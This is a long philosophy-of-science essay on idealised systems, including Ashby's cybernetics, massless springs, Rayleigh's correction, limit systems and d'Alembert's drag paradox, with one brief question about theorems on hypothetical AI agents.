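# Idealised systems as a method: what machines that cannot exist teach about real ones

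## Ashby's defence of studying machines that do not exist

An idealised system is an imaginary system that scientists study to learn about real ones. Physicists work with springs that weigh nothing and planes without friction, and economists with agents who know everything. None of these exist, but results about them guide the design of real engines and markets. Philosophers of science have long asked why this works, and whether it still works when nobody has built the real system either.

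W. Ross Ashby defended the study of machines that do not exist in less than a page of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby, a British psychiatrist and director of research at Barnwood House in Gloucester, wrote the book mainly for physiologists, psychologists and sociologists. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had defined cybernetics, then a young subject, as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby treated it as a theory of how things behave, whatever they are made of. A regular oscillation interests the cyberneticist in the same way whether it is in the position of a point on a wheel or the voltage in a circuit.

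A theory that general covers machines nobody has ever seen, and in section 1/4 of the book Ashby answers the complaint that some of his machines are "not represented among the machines found among us". He replies that mathematical physics has long done the same thing with obvious success, giving a prominent place to springs without mass, particles with mass but no volume, and gases that behave perfectly. He grants that these things do not exist, but physicists still need the theory of the massless spring in their practical work. Its properties matter to anyone who wants to understand "a system even as simple as a watch".

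This is an effective reply to people who think unreal systems are a waste of time, but it is less clear as a justification. The passage and the two sections around it (1/3 and 1/5) contain at least three different arguments, and Ashby moves between them without saying so.

### Model, target, idealisation, abstraction

A model is a system that someone studies in place of another, such as the equations for a weight on a massless spring. The target system is the real or possible system that the model is used to learn about, such as the watch on the repairer's bench. Choosing a target means deciding which of an object's variables to study. Berrisford, in *Von Foerster's ideas*, quotes Ashby's remark that every material object contains "no less than an infinity of variables", and so an infinity of possible systems. The watch's balance wheel has a position and a speed, but the watch also has a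 temperature, a resale value and a smell.

An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood in the description of a system, such as "this spring has zero mass." An abstraction leaves a feature out without saying anything false about it, as when a description of the spring omits its colour. Sanchez Dorado's *Abstraction as Strategy* quotes the philosopher Martin Jones, for whom abstraction is "a matter of complete silence" about the omitted features, and contrasts this with Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that idealised modelling involves making things up for the sake of simplicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, Nancy Cartwright and some others allow abstractions to be false too, for instance when they neglect a factor that has a causal effect. Jones's stricter usage is more helpful for reading Ashby because some of his examples contain a falsehood and others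 don't, and a defence of one kind does not automatically cover the other.

The word "non-existent" also covers two different cases. A massless spring cannot exist, whereas many of Ashby's unfamiliar machines simply "have not yet been made, either by Man or by Nature" (1/3). The physicist's model is unreal, but its target, the watch, exists, so anyone can check the model against it. With an unbuilt machine, the target itself is missing. The only evidence the passage offers, the success of mathematical physics, therefore comes from a situation that differs from Ashby's own in perhaps the most important respect.

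### The watch and the argument from closeness

The most natural reading of the watch example is that the massless spring is close to a real one. A watch spring weighs little compared with what it moves, so treating its weight as zero introduces a small error, and a physicist can work out how small. Ashby does not actually write this. He mentions only "certain properties" of the massless spring and leaves the reader to supply the rest. He does make the argument explicitly elsewhere, though, in section 3/3, where he has to defend an idealisation of his own. His machines move from state to state in separate jumps, like a bank balance that changes by a penny at a time, while most machines, natural or man-made, run smoothly. He answers that the jumps only have to become small enough for the jumping machine to come as near as anyone likes to the smooth one. (He adds that scientists observe nature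 at separate moments anyway, so that much of the supposed smoothness is the observer's own contribution.)

One of Ashby's examples, a heated iron casting, can show why the jumps must be "small enough". Suppose the casting cools towards room temperature, always losing heat at a rate that would remove the whole excess in one hour if it continued. The smooth law then leaves 36.8% of the excess after an hour. In a version with jumps of length h hours, each jump multiplies the excess by 1 − h. Ten jumps of a tenth of an hour leave 34.9%, and a hundred jumps of a hundredth leave 36.6%, so the jumping machine gets closer to the smooth one as the jumps shrink, as Ashby promised. But with jumps of three hours the multiplier is −2. Unlike any real iron, the imaginary casting falls below room temperature by twice the original excess, then rises above it by four times that excess, and keeps swinging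 more widely.

So the argument from closeness always depends on a condition about size. It also rests on the assumption that a system whose properties are closer to the ideal will behave more like the ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this second requirement to Ronald Laymon and notes that it does not always hold.

### Geometry and the argument from membership

In section 1/3, just before he discusses the massless spring, Ashby compares cybernetics with geometry. He writes that geometers once distrusted any form they could not show in ordinary space. Geometry now covers far more shapes and spaces than exist on earth, with the earthly ones as special cases. Ashby intends cybernetics to do the same for machines. Its subject is "all possible machines", and it offers a framework in which each individual machine has a place.

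A proof about every machine of a defined kind applies to a particular machine because it is of that kind, just as a proof about every triangle applies to a particular triangle because it is a triangle. Nobody needs to estimate how close the particular case is to an ideal one, and on the face of it the proof doesn't rely on anything false. Ashby's law of requisite variety, which sets a limit on what any regulator can achieve, is meant to be a result of this sort.

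The wide view also changes which questions a scientist can ask. Ashby's example in 1/5 is a rabbit's ovum. Biologists used to ask why the ovum grows at all, and found answers in its fats, its enzymes and its supply of energy. The cyberneticist takes growth for granted and asks why the ovum becomes a rabbit rather than a dog, a fish or a shapeless tumour. No rabbit's ovum becomes a fish, but a biologist who never imagines such outcomes has no restriction to explain. This use of unreal cases is modest, because they only supply the question, and the biologist must find the answer by other means.

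Membership in the class can prove something only if the class is defined, and Ashby defines it in chapter 3. A determinate machine is anything that behaves like a closed, single-valued transformation. "Single-valued" means that each state has exactly one successor, and "closed" means that the successor is always one of the listed states. A clock in good order qualifies, as does a colony of bacteria that doubles every hour. Ashby also counts the courtship of the stickleback, in which each move by one fish sets off the next move by the other. A colony that grows somewhat unpredictably does not qualify, because the same number of bacteria can lead to different numbers an hour later.

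His most entertaining example comes in section 4/15, as an exercise. The owner of an old house writes to a friend for help. Two ghostly noises, a ribald Singing and a sardonic Laughter, make the place almost uninhabitable, but he has found by testing that they obey exact laws, and that he can influence them by playing the organ or burning incense. In any minute each noise is either sounding or silent, and what happens in one minute fixes what happens in the next:

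- The Singing carries on as it was (sounding or silent), unless there was organ-playing and no Laughter, in which case it switches to the opposite.
- If incense was burning, the Laughter copies what the Singing was doing. If no incense was burning, the Laughter does the reverse.

At the time of writing both noises are sounding. How does he get the house quiet and keep it quiet?

The house has four possible states and the owner has four possible actions each minute, so a table of sixteen cells describes the whole machine. Each cell gives the state of the house in the next minute.

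| State now | No organ, no incense | Organ only | Incense only | Organ and incense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singing and Laughter | Singing | Singing | Singing and Laughter | Singing and Laughter |
| Singing | Singing | Quiet | Singing and Laughter | Laughter |
| Laughter | Laughter | Laughter | Quiet | Quiet |
| Quiet | Laughter | Singing and Laughter | Quiet | Singing |

The answer can be read straight off. For the first minute he burns no incense, which stops the Laughter whether or not he plays the organ. For the second minute he plays the organ, still without incense, which stops the Singing and keeps the Laughter silent. From then on he must burn incense all the time and never play the organ again. No quicker route exists. Someone relying on common sense would probably get the last instruction wrong, because if the incense goes out in a silent house, the Laughter starts again a minute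 later.

As a follow-up, Ashby asks whether the incense has an immediate effect on the Singing. The table shows that it has none, because for any given state and use of the organ, the Singing does the same thing the next minute with or without incense. But incense acts on the Singing indirectly, by altering the Laughter, which determines whether the organ will affect the Singing. Anyone who varied the incense and watched only the next minute's Singing would wrongly conclude that incense was irrelevant to it.

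The solution uses no facts about what ghosts are or how incense acts on them. In the terms defined above, the description is an abstraction and contains no idealisation, because it omits what the house is made of but includes nothing false about it. The solution would apply unchanged to two lamps and two switches wired to follow the same rules. Ashby uses the exercise to support his claim that cybernetics does not take its laws from the properties of matter, and it seems to me hard to fault for that purpose.

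The example relies on the owner's assurance in his letter that his laws are "obscure but infallible", which nobody investigating a real house gets. Suppose the Singing breaks its rule just once and starts up in the quiet house while the incense burns. According to the table, both noises will then sound, and with incense alone they will go on for ever, although the owner is following his instructions exactly. A stray burst of Laughter, by contrast, would die away within a minute. A proof about members of a class need not hold for a system that is nearly a member, just as a theorem about triangles is not strictly true of a wobbly triangle drawn in chalk. Applying the result to such a system requires the argument from closeness again, to show that nearly belonging is good enough.

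### Amphioxus and the argument from importance

Straight after discussing the watch, Ashby adds that the biologist "knows and uses the same principle" when he studies Amphioxus, or some extinct animal, in far more detail than its present ecological or economic importance warrants. Amphioxus is a small, fishlike sea creature without a backbone, and zoologists value it because it helps them understand animals that have one.

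It is doubtful that this is the same principle. Amphioxus exists, and the extinct forms once did. The zoologist need not pretend anything false about the animal, claim that it closely resembles a horse, or prove a theorem about all animals that then applies to it. The point is about where to spend effort, since how common a form is has little bearing on how much we can learn from it. That is surely right, but it leaves open which rare forms repay the effort. Amphioxus is a good choice because it is related to the vertebrates. An imaginary machine has no relatives by descent, so its advocate needs some other reason to study it.

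Ashby then claims that in cybernetics, too, certain types of mechanism are especially important, however rare they are on earth, and he refers the reader to section 3/3, on machines that move in jumps. The reasons he gives there are that such machines are free of vagueness and permit secure deductions, and that small jumps come close to smooth motion. The first reason is about convenience and the second is again about closeness. Neither shows that a form can be important in the way Amphioxus is.

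### Why each argument needs its own test

The three arguments fail in different ways and need different evidence. A physicist can test closeness by measuring the watch, or by putting the spring's mass back into the equations and seeing how much the answer changes. Neither check helps with membership, which depends on whether the real system satisfies the definition. Even if it does, a result can be true of every member and still be too weak to be useful. Showing importance requires explaining what the odd case shares with the cases people care about. Success with one argument does not carry over to the others, so the physicist's long record with massless springs cannot by itself justify a theory of all possible machines.

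Ashby himself was thinking about machines that had not been built. In his preface he promises principles that a designer could use to build machines with the brain's powers of regulation, and near the end of the book he asks whether people might construct a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. Researchers now prove theorems about hypothetical AI agents, some with unlimited computing power, and analyse schemes for shutting down or overseeing AI systems that nobody has built yet. Which conclusions about real AI systems drawn from that work, if any, do closeness, membership and importance each support?

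## How far a massless spring differs from a real one

Ashby left his readers to work out which properties of the massless spring matter to a watch, and how closely a real spring shares them. The usual example for the calculation is a spring that connects a wall to a load of mass M on a smooth table. The spring has mass m and stiffness k, so stretching it by a distance z takes a force of kz.

### The massless period and Rayleigh's correction

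If the spring has no mass, the tension must be the same all the way along it. Otherwise some piece of spring would feel a stronger pull on one side than on the other, and a piece with a net force and no mass would accelerate infinitely fast. The pull on the load therefore depends only on the total stretch, and Newton's second law for the load is

M × acceleration = −kz

A load that obeys this law swings back and forth as z = A cos ωt, and substituting that motion into the equation gives Mω² = k. One full swing takes 2π/ω, so the period is

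T = 2π√(M/k)

A 1 kg load on a massless spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre would have a period of 0.628 seconds. The period does not depend on the width of the swing, A.

In a real spring, the coils have to move too. Those next to the load move almost as fast as the load, while those next to the wall barely move. In *The Theory of Sound*, first published in 1877, the physicist Lord Rayleigh allowed for this when the load is much heavier than the rod or spring that holds it. He assumed the spring still stretches evenly, as a massless one would, and worked out how much energy its motion adds.

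Call the spring's length l and the load's speed u. A thin slice of spring of length dy, at distance y from the wall, has mass (m/l)dy and moves at speed (y/l)u. Its kinetic energy is half its mass times its speed squared, or ½(m/l)(y²/l²)u² dy. Adding up the slices from the wall to the load gives ½(m/3)u², because the integral of y² from 0 to l is l³/3. The moving parts together have kinetic energy ½(M + m/3)u², exactly as if the spring weighed nothing and the load were heavier by a third of the spring's mass. The corrected period is

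T = 2π√((M + m/3)/k)

If the spring in the example weighs 100 grams, the period rises from 0.628 to 0.639 seconds.

The correction assumes that the spring stretches evenly, which cannot be quite right. A spring stretches evenly only if the tension is the same everywhere, and that is true only of a massless spring. In a spring with mass, the tension at the wall end has to pull back the coils as well as the load, so at the ends of the swing the spring stretches most near the wall.

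### The exact condition

Milstein (2024), in *Non-trivial solution to a simple problem*, drops the assumption that the spring is massless. He replaces the spring with a row of N small balls, each of mass m/N, joined by short springs of stiffness Nk, and applies Newton's law to each ball. The short springs are massless, so the derivation still uses the idealisation on a smaller scale. As N grows, the equations for the balls turn into the equation for waves that travel along the spring at speed l√(k/m).

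A steady vibration has to fit two conditions. The end at the wall stays still, and the tension at the other end must equal the load's mass times its acceleration. The first gives the vibration the shape of a sine curve starting from zero at the wall. Putting that curve into the second leaves

β tan β = m/M, where β = ω√(m/k)

No formula gives β directly, but a calculator can quickly find the smallest solution. The true period is then 2π√(m/k)/β. The table compares this period with the massless period and Rayleigh's.

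| Spring's mass as a share of the load's (m/M) | True period, against the massless one | Rayleigh's period, against the massless one | Amount by which Rayleigh's period is too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17% longer | 0.17% longer | about 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 1.66% longer | 1.65% longer | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% longer | 8.0% longer | 0.2% |
| 1 | 16.2% longer | 15.5% longer | 0.7% |
| 10 | 121% longer | 108% longer | 5.9% |
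| No load | Massless period is zero | Massless period is zero | 9.3% |

For light springs, the massless formula has an error of about a sixth of the ratio of the spring's mass to the load's. The spring acts as if a third of its mass were added to the load, and the square root in the formula halves the effect. If the spring has a tenth of the load's mass, the error is less than 2%.

Rayleigh's correction remains accurate far outside the case he meant it for. For a spring as heavy as its load, Stokey, in *Vibration of Systems Having Distributed Mass and Elasticity*, a chapter of an engineering handbook, finds an exact value of β = 0.860, compared with 0.866 by Rayleigh's method. He also explains that the method always errs in the same direction, because guessing the wrong shape for a vibration makes the calculated frequency too high and the period too short.

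With no load, the massless theory gives a period of zero, because nothing in the system has mass. A real spring with a free end still vibrates, and Rayleigh separately found that its period is the time a pulse takes to travel four times the spring's length. This is 4√(m/k), or 0.126 seconds for the spring in the example. A massless spring would need a load of 4m/π², about 0.41m, to have the same period. The familiar m/3 therefore applies to heavily loaded springs, but not to all loads.

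Milstein wrote his paper because he kept finding the m/3 formula presented as the correct answer in school Olympiads, online lessons and university tests. He calls that answer wrong because a spring with mass has infinitely many frequencies and the formula gives only one, but he also shows that this one is close to the lowest frequency at every ratio of masses. Both judgements are fair, since the formula can approximate the lowest frequency without describing the others.

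Stokey's condition is exact only for another idealised system, in which the spring's mass is spread evenly along its length and the load is perfectly rigid. He points out that every real mass has some elasticity. Even when a rod's mass is included, an error remains because the rod gets thinner as it stretches, so its material also has to move sideways. Rayleigh estimated this error and judged it nearly undetectable in the slower vibrations of rods of ordinary proportions.

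### What a spring without mass cannot do

The table covers only the period of the slowest vibration. The massless theory leaves out other properties altogether. If someone jerks the load, a massless spring passes the jerk to the wall at once, because its tension is uniform along its length at every moment. In a real spring, the jerk travels as a wave and arrives after a delay of √(m/k). In the example, this is 0.03 seconds, or about a twentieth of the period.

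The waves also allow the spring to vibrate in other patterns, or modes, each with its own frequency, given by the larger solutions of β tan β = m/M. In the next mode above the slowest, the load stays almost still while the coils in the middle swing about thirty times as far, some sixteen times a second. Milstein calculated how noticeable the higher modes would be if a person slowly stretched the spring and let go. For a light spring, their total share of the energy is (m/M)²/45, or about one part in 4,500 when the spring has a tenth of the load's mass. Without a load, it is 19%.

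A gentle release therefore hides the difference, but a motor that pushes the load back and forth at the frequency of a higher mode reveals it. The vibration of the coils then keeps growing until friction or damage stops it, however light the spring. Engineers call this spring surge. *Rod Longitudinal Natural Frequency*, a technical page by the vibration-measurement firm enDAQ, warns of it in race-car engines and in coil springs used as isolation mounts under equipment. An engineer who modelled such a spring as massless would get its slowest period nearly right but could not foresee the surge.

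*Relativistic spring-mass system* (2018) shows that adding small corrections to the massless solution recovers only the slowest mode. As the spring gets lighter, the frequencies of the higher modes rise without limit, so the massless spring has no corresponding modes to correct. Whether a light spring is close to a massless one therefore depends on the question as well as on the mass. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, proposes a reading of idealisations that fits this well. Someone who sets a quantity to zero may be asserting that it is negligible for a given purpose, and is usually not asserting that it is zero. The claim that it is negligible can be true or false. "The spring's mass is negligible" is true for timing a heavy load to within 2%, but false for predicting surge in the same spring.

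### Back to the watch

In a watch, the load is the balance, a small wheel that twists to and fro, and the spring is a flat spiral fixed at its outer end. Moment of inertia resists the twisting, and it depends on both the amount of mass and its distance from the axis. The nearest case Stokey treats is a disc on the end of a twisting shaft. The equations have the same form as before, and the correction adds a third of the shaft's moment of inertia to the disc's. In his worked example, with heavy steel discs on a thinner shaft, the corrected formula agrees with the exact answer to three significant figures. A spiral would need a fraction other than a third, because the coils that turn furthest lie closest to the axis.

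Watches are demanding, though. Suppose the spring's moment of inertia were only a thousandth of the balance's, and take a third as a rough guide. The massless formula would then be out by one part in 6,000, and a watch built to it would lose about 14 seconds a day. A watchmaker deals with that by comparing the finished watch with a better clock and adjusting it, so the error does no harm as long as it stays constant. What the massless theory gives the watchmaker is general guidance: the period grows with the balance's inertia, shrinks with the spring's stiffness, and does not depend on how far the balance swings. This last property, which matters most in a timekeeper, survives the addition of mass completely. In the wave theory each mode still keeps the same period however widely it swings. (Real balance springs depart from it for other reasons, such as not obeying the force law perfectly.)

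A physicist who uses the massless spring for a watch can calculate the error this introduces. The ratio of the two inertias is small, and it is known or at least measurable. The physicist can work out the error from that ratio using a richer theory, which includes the massless spring as the case m = 0. Without that theory, nobody could tell whether a ratio of one tenth meant an error of 2% or 50%.

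Measurements show that the richer theory is right about real springs. In *An undergraduate study of harmonic and parametric motion* (2012), students put different loads on a spring, timed the oscillations with a stopwatch, and plotted the load against the square of the period. According to the massless formula, the plot should be a straight line through the origin. The students got a straight line that missed the origin by a third of the spring's mass, as Rayleigh's formula requires. *The parametric spring-mass system, its connection with non-linear optics* (2014) reports the same result from another class. In both studies, light loads moved irregularly, so the students relied on heavier ones. The mass of the coils may not be the cause of that irregularity, since a hanging load can also swing like a pendulum. The straight line cannot be extended to a spring with no load, where m/3 is the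 wrong figure.

The same reasoning applies to other arrangements. *Normal coordinates in a system of coupled oscillators* (2020) treats two blocks in a row, connected to each other and to the walls by three springs. When the blocks move together, the middle spring moves with them without stretching, so its whole mass is added to theirs, along with a third of the mass of each outer spring. The measured frequencies agreed better with the theory once it included these masses.

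A sceptic could reply that none of this requires an imaginary spring. *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi, 2022) sets out the philosopher John Norton's distinction between an idealisation, which introduces a second system, and an approximation, which describes the real system inexactly. Norton's example is a stone falling through thin air. One can describe a second stone falling in a vacuum, or take the formula for the real stone and drop the small terms. The watch allows the same choice. A physicist who has the fuller theory of the real spring can find that m/M is tiny, drop it, and arrive at 2π√(M/k) without imagining a massless spring, which is then just a convenience.

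### Galilean idealisation and its critics

Ernan McMullin, a philosopher of science, gave the classic account of this practice in "Galilean Idealization" (1985). He traced it to Galileo, who studied the causes in a situation one at a time before combining them. Scientists may simplify the physical situation, as when an experimenter polishes a table to reduce friction, or they may simplify the model, as with the massless spring. In either case they can later add the complications back, which is the simplest form of de-idealisation. The term also covers any other check that relaxes an idealised model's false assumptions or compares the model with a less idealised one or with measurements.

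McMullin also held that adding complications back improves a model only if the original captured something of the object's real structure, so a successful correction is evidence that it did. Bakshi finds this "a cheap way out". The spring example suggests that the argument has some force when nobody adjusts the correction to suit the data. Rayleigh's m/3 comes only from the geometry of a stretching spring, and the students' graphs agreed with it. If the students had chosen the fraction that best fitted their data, the agreement would have shown much less.

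Other philosophers object that scientists seldom do what McMullin describes. Angela Potochnik argued in 2017 that idealisations in science are rampant and unchecked. In her view, some are permanent because they help scientists represent the causes they care about, or because no one can do the full calculation. Making the representation more accurate, she says, "is not taken to be a goal". She adds that scientists make little effort to show that the factors they leave out are unimportant.

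Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue against the idea that adding detail back is simply idealising in reverse. Scientists rarely start with a full description of the world and remove parts of it. They often start with a simple model, so they have no list of removed parts to restore, and adding detail may mean recomposing or reformulating the model. Even the spring, about the easiest case there is, partly supports their view. The equation M × acceleration = −kz has no term for the spring's mass. Rayleigh's shortcut fits into this equation, but to include the mass properly, Milstein had to describe the motion of every point of the spring instead of one number, z, and use a different kind of equation.

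But this point concerns only how hard the work is, not whether anyone may rely on an idealised model without doing some of it.

### Partial checks

Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, accept much of the criticism but deny that it settles the matter. They agree that nobody can return to a complete description of a real system, because nobody has ever had one. If using an idealisation required that, no idealisation in physics would be justified. They argue that a user needs evidence that the model comes close enough, in the respects that matter for the purpose, to something more realistic, which may contain idealisations of its own. After checking this, the user can keep working with the simpler model. Luo and Chua describe three kinds of check.

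The first stays within one family of models and varies a quantity. Reducing the spring's mass to zero is a check of this kind. Luo and Chua's own example is the perfect gas, which also appears on Ashby's list. The perfect gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no room and do not attract one another. The van der Waals equation allows for both effects:

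(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a measures the attraction between particles and b the volume they take up. Setting both to zero gives the perfect gas law, and for real gases the two equations nearly agree at low pressure and high temperature. Comparing them therefore shows where users can trust the perfect gas law, even though the van der Waals equation still treats particles as featureless hard spheres.

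Sometimes no such quantity is available, and physicists compare models built on different principles. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry. They contained singularities, where gravity becomes infinite, and many physicists suspected that the symmetry had produced them. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities arise under much more general conditions, without symmetry. Their proofs assumed that there are regions where even outgoing light is pulled inwards, and later mathematical work showed how such regions can form. Luo and Chua also allow comparisons with models of other phenomena. They discuss an argument that gravitational waves carry energy, which draws on the physical similarity between these waves and electromagnetic waves. This is weaker evidence, and Luo and Chua make the conclusion depend on accepting the similarity.

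The third check is whether the gaps between predictions and measurements shrink as the model is refined, across different experiments. A single success proves little. Newton's theory of gravity at first gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns, but Alexis Clairaut accounted for the rest by carrying the calculation further. Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons follow fixed orbits, predicted a constant of the hydrogen spectrum correctly to three figures, and early refinements helped. But later experiments revealed errors that no refinement removed, and physicists abandoned the model.

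The evidence from the Ising model, a very simple picture of a magnet that physicists also apply to gases, seems less impressive at first. One number describes how a gas behaves at its critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Older theories gave 3 for this number and the Ising model gave about 5.2, while experiments suggested about 4.2, so the model was only slightly closer. Better support came later, as further work on both the model and the experiments narrowed the gap.

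Luo and Chua's reply succeeds against the claim that justifying an idealisation means removing all of it. It is less effective against Potochnik's claim about what scientists usually do, because a set of well-chosen cases, all from physics, cannot show how common checking is. The people who set Milstein's exam problem may well fit her description. Their formula was still nearly right, but only a calculation like his could show them how close it was, or that it does not describe surge.

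## When an ideal case misleads about real ones

As a loaded spring gets lighter, its period approaches that of a massless spring. Not every idealisation works like this. A system with a tiny amount of some quantity can behave noticeably differently from a system with none, and mathematical physics, whose success Ashby relied on, contains a famous example.

### Limit properties and limit systems

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, explains how the assumption can fail. In his terms, an approximation describes the real system inexactly, and an idealisation does so by introducing a second, imaginary system. Anyone can turn an idealisation into an approximation by keeping the formula and dropping the imaginary system. The opposite step, which Norton calls promotion, does not always work. For example, a colony of bacteria that keeps doubling grows almost exponentially. The exponential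 formula is inexact because the number of bacteria must be a whole number, but this matters less as the colony grows. Yet an infinite colony does not obey the formula perfectly. Its number is infinite at every moment, so the formula reduces to "infinity equals infinity" and no longer describes growth.

Promotion usually involves a limit. The physicist imagines a series of systems in which some quantity grows or shrinks, and follows one property along the series. The value this property approaches is the limit property. The limit system is the imaginary system in which the quantity is infinite or zero. It is a good stand-in for the later members of the series only if it has the limit property.

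Norton uses the ratio of a body's surface area to its volume to show how an ideal case can mislead about real ones. Each of his examples begins with a sphere of radius 1, which has an area of 4π, a volume of 4π/3 and therefore a ratio of 3.

Inserting a cylinder of radius 1 and length *a* between the two halves of a unit sphere makes a capsule with area 2π*a* + 4π and volume π*a* + 4π/3. As *a* grows, the rounded ends matter less and the ratio of area to volume approaches 2. In this case the limit system, an infinite cylinder, has the limit property, a ratio of 2, because each unit of its length has an area of 2π and a volume of π.

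Stretching the sphere evenly in one direction instead gives an ellipsoid of length 2a. Its volume is 4πa/3 and its area approaches π²a as a grows, so the ratio of area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.356. Yet the middle of the ellipsoid approaches a cylinder of radius 1, and the limit system is the same infinite cylinder as before, with a ratio of 2.

The difference comes from the ellipsoid's taper. At a distance x from the middle, its radius is √(1 − x²/a²). The average radius along its length is π/4 and the average squared radius is 2/3, however large a is. The area of a long ellipsoid depends on the first average and its volume on the second, so the ratio of area to volume is 2 × (π/4)/(2/3) = 3π/4. Stretching the ellipsoid moves its narrow parts further from the middle, but they always make up the same share of its length. The limit system is a cylinder, which has no narrow parts,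 so both averages are 1 and the ratio is 2.

In the last example, the sphere's radius r increases. Its ratio of surface area to volume, 3/r, approaches zero, but no limit system exists, because a sphere consists of the points at a fixed distance from a centre, and no point is infinitely far from another.

| Length of the body | Capsule | Ellipsoid | Growing sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
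| 20 | 2.069 | 2.367 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 2.007 | 2.356 | 0.03 |
| Value that the ratio approaches | 2 | 2.356 | 0 |
| Ratio in the limit system | 2 | 2 | No such system |

Using the infinite cylinder to estimate the ratio for a long ellipsoid gives an answer 15% too low, and the error does not shrink for longer ellipsoids. Studying the cylinder more closely would not reveal the mistake, since the same cylinder works well for capsules.

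Treating bodies as particles with mass but no volume, which are on Ashby's list, can also mislead. To predict how two hard balls move after a collision, a physicist has to find six numbers, three for each ball's velocity. Conservation of momentum supplies three equations and conservation of energy a fourth. The rest follows because the balls push each other at right angles to the plane in which they touch. Norton points out that two colliding points have no such plane, so the laws do not determine the outcome, although they do for balls of any size above zero. This problem does not affect an astronomer who treats planets as points, because the planets do not collide.

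### The fluid that exerts no drag

Viscosity is the internal friction of a fluid. Honey has a lot of it, and water and air have little. If a body sits in a steady stream of fluid that has no viscosity, cannot be compressed, and flows smoothly round the body without swirling, the drag on the body is exactly zero.

*Genesis of d'Alembert's paradox and analytical elaboration of the drag problem* (Grimberg, Pauls and Frisch, 2008) gives a short proof based on energy. If the body met drag as it moved through still fluid, whatever pushes it would have to do work all the time, and that energy would have to go somewhere. A smooth flow without viscosity cannot turn the energy into heat, and a flow of this kind does not carry it off into the distance, so no work is done and there is no drag.

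The pressures on a sphere show the same thing in more detail. The fluid stops at the very front, where the pressure is highest, then speeds up towards the widest part, where the pressure is lowest, and slows down again behind it. At an angle θ from the front, it slides over the surface at 1.5 sin θ times the speed of the stream, V. If the fluid has density ρ, the pressure there differs from the pressure in the distant stream by

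½ρV²(1 − 2.25 sin²θ)

The pressure is the same at θ and at 180° − θ, so the push on the back of the sphere cancels the push on the front.

Leonhard Euler nearly reached this result in 1745, but he would not believe it of water or air, only that it might hold for the subtle ether he supposed to surround the planets. According to Grimberg and his co-authors, Jean le Rond d'Alembert was the first to recognise it as a paradox, in 1768, though only for bodies whose front and back match. In 1846 Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant extended it to bodies of any shape and suggested the missing viscosity as a possible cause.

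Engineers write the drag on a real body as ½CρV²A, where A is the area that the body presents to the stream and C is its drag coefficient. D'Alembert's result is that C = 0. For a real sphere, C depends on the Reynolds number, which is speed times diameter times density, divided by viscosity. According to a wind-tunnel handout from Penn State, C is nearly constant for Reynolds numbers from about 1,000 to 200,000, and is between 0.4 and 0.5 at the upper end. The viscosity could therefore fall by a factor of 200 with little effect on the drag. A ball 10 centimetres across in a wind of 10 metres per second is well inside this range, and the wind pushes it with a force of about 0.2 newtons, the weight of 20 grams.

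At a Reynolds number of 400,000, the coefficient has dropped to just under 0.1. This could look like the start of a descent to zero, but NASA's *Drag of a Sphere* describes the low drag as confined to a limited range, beyond which it climbs again. (Golf balls have dimples because a rough surface brings on the drop at lower speeds.)

### Prandtl's boundary layer

Ludwig Prandtl explained the discrepancy in *Motion of Fluids with Very Little Viscosity* (1904) by dividing the flow into two regions. In a thin layer next to the body, now known as the boundary layer, viscosity matters however small it is. Outside the layer, the fluid behaves almost as if it had no viscosity.

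The layer exists because real fluid sticks to a surface. Its speed is zero at the surface and rises to nearly the full speed of the stream a short distance away. Friction equals the viscosity multiplied by the steepness of this rise, so even a small viscosity can produce noticeable friction if the rise is steep. The thickness of the layer varies with the square root of the viscosity. If the viscosity falls to a hundredth of its value, the layer becomes a tenth as thick, the speed rises ten times as steeply, and the friction falls to a tenth.

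So as viscosity approaches zero, friction does too, though more slowly, and it cannot by itself explain a drag coefficient that stays near 0.4. Teaching notes from the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering (2000) explain that a boundary layer that stayed attached to the body would produce almost no drag.

Prandtl's explanation also covers the back of the body, where the pressure rises in the direction of the flow. Fluid needs energy of motion to move into higher pressure. The fluid outside the layer has enough, but friction has used up some of the energy of the fluid inside it, so that fluid cannot continue and turns away from the surface, which engineers call separation. On a sphere, Thermopedia puts separation at about 80° from the front once the Reynolds number reaches about 1,000. This is slightly ahead of the widest part because the separated flow also changes the pressures further forward.

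A broad wake forms behind the separation point, and the pressure there never recovers to its level at the front of the sphere, so it no longer cancels the push on the front. John Anderson, a historian of aerodynamics, writes in Physics Today (2005) that when the separated region is large, the drag from this imbalance is usually much larger than the drag from friction.

Lowering the viscosity makes the boundary layer thinner but does not stop it from separating. Prandtl concluded that the flow pattern stays the same as the viscosity goes to zero, and that for a sphere this pattern differs greatly from the ideal one. To test the mechanism, he placed a cylinder with a slot along it in a water tank and sucked a little water through the slot to remove the boundary layer from one side. On that side the flow stopped separating and followed the surface as far as the slot. This is better evidence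 than a matching drag figure would have been, because he removed the supposed cause and the effect disappeared.

The mathematical reason is that an ideal fluid has to meet one fewer condition at the surface of a body than a viscous fluid does. Neither can flow into the body, but a viscous fluid must also stick to the surface, while an ideal fluid can slide along it. The equations can meet this extra condition only because they contain a viscous term, which vanishes when the viscosity is zero. Mathematicians call a problem singular when setting a small quantity to zero changes the problem's character in this way. Halving the mass of a light spring halves the error from calculating its period as if it were massless, but halving the viscosity of air barely changes the error in d'Alembert's prediction of zero drag.

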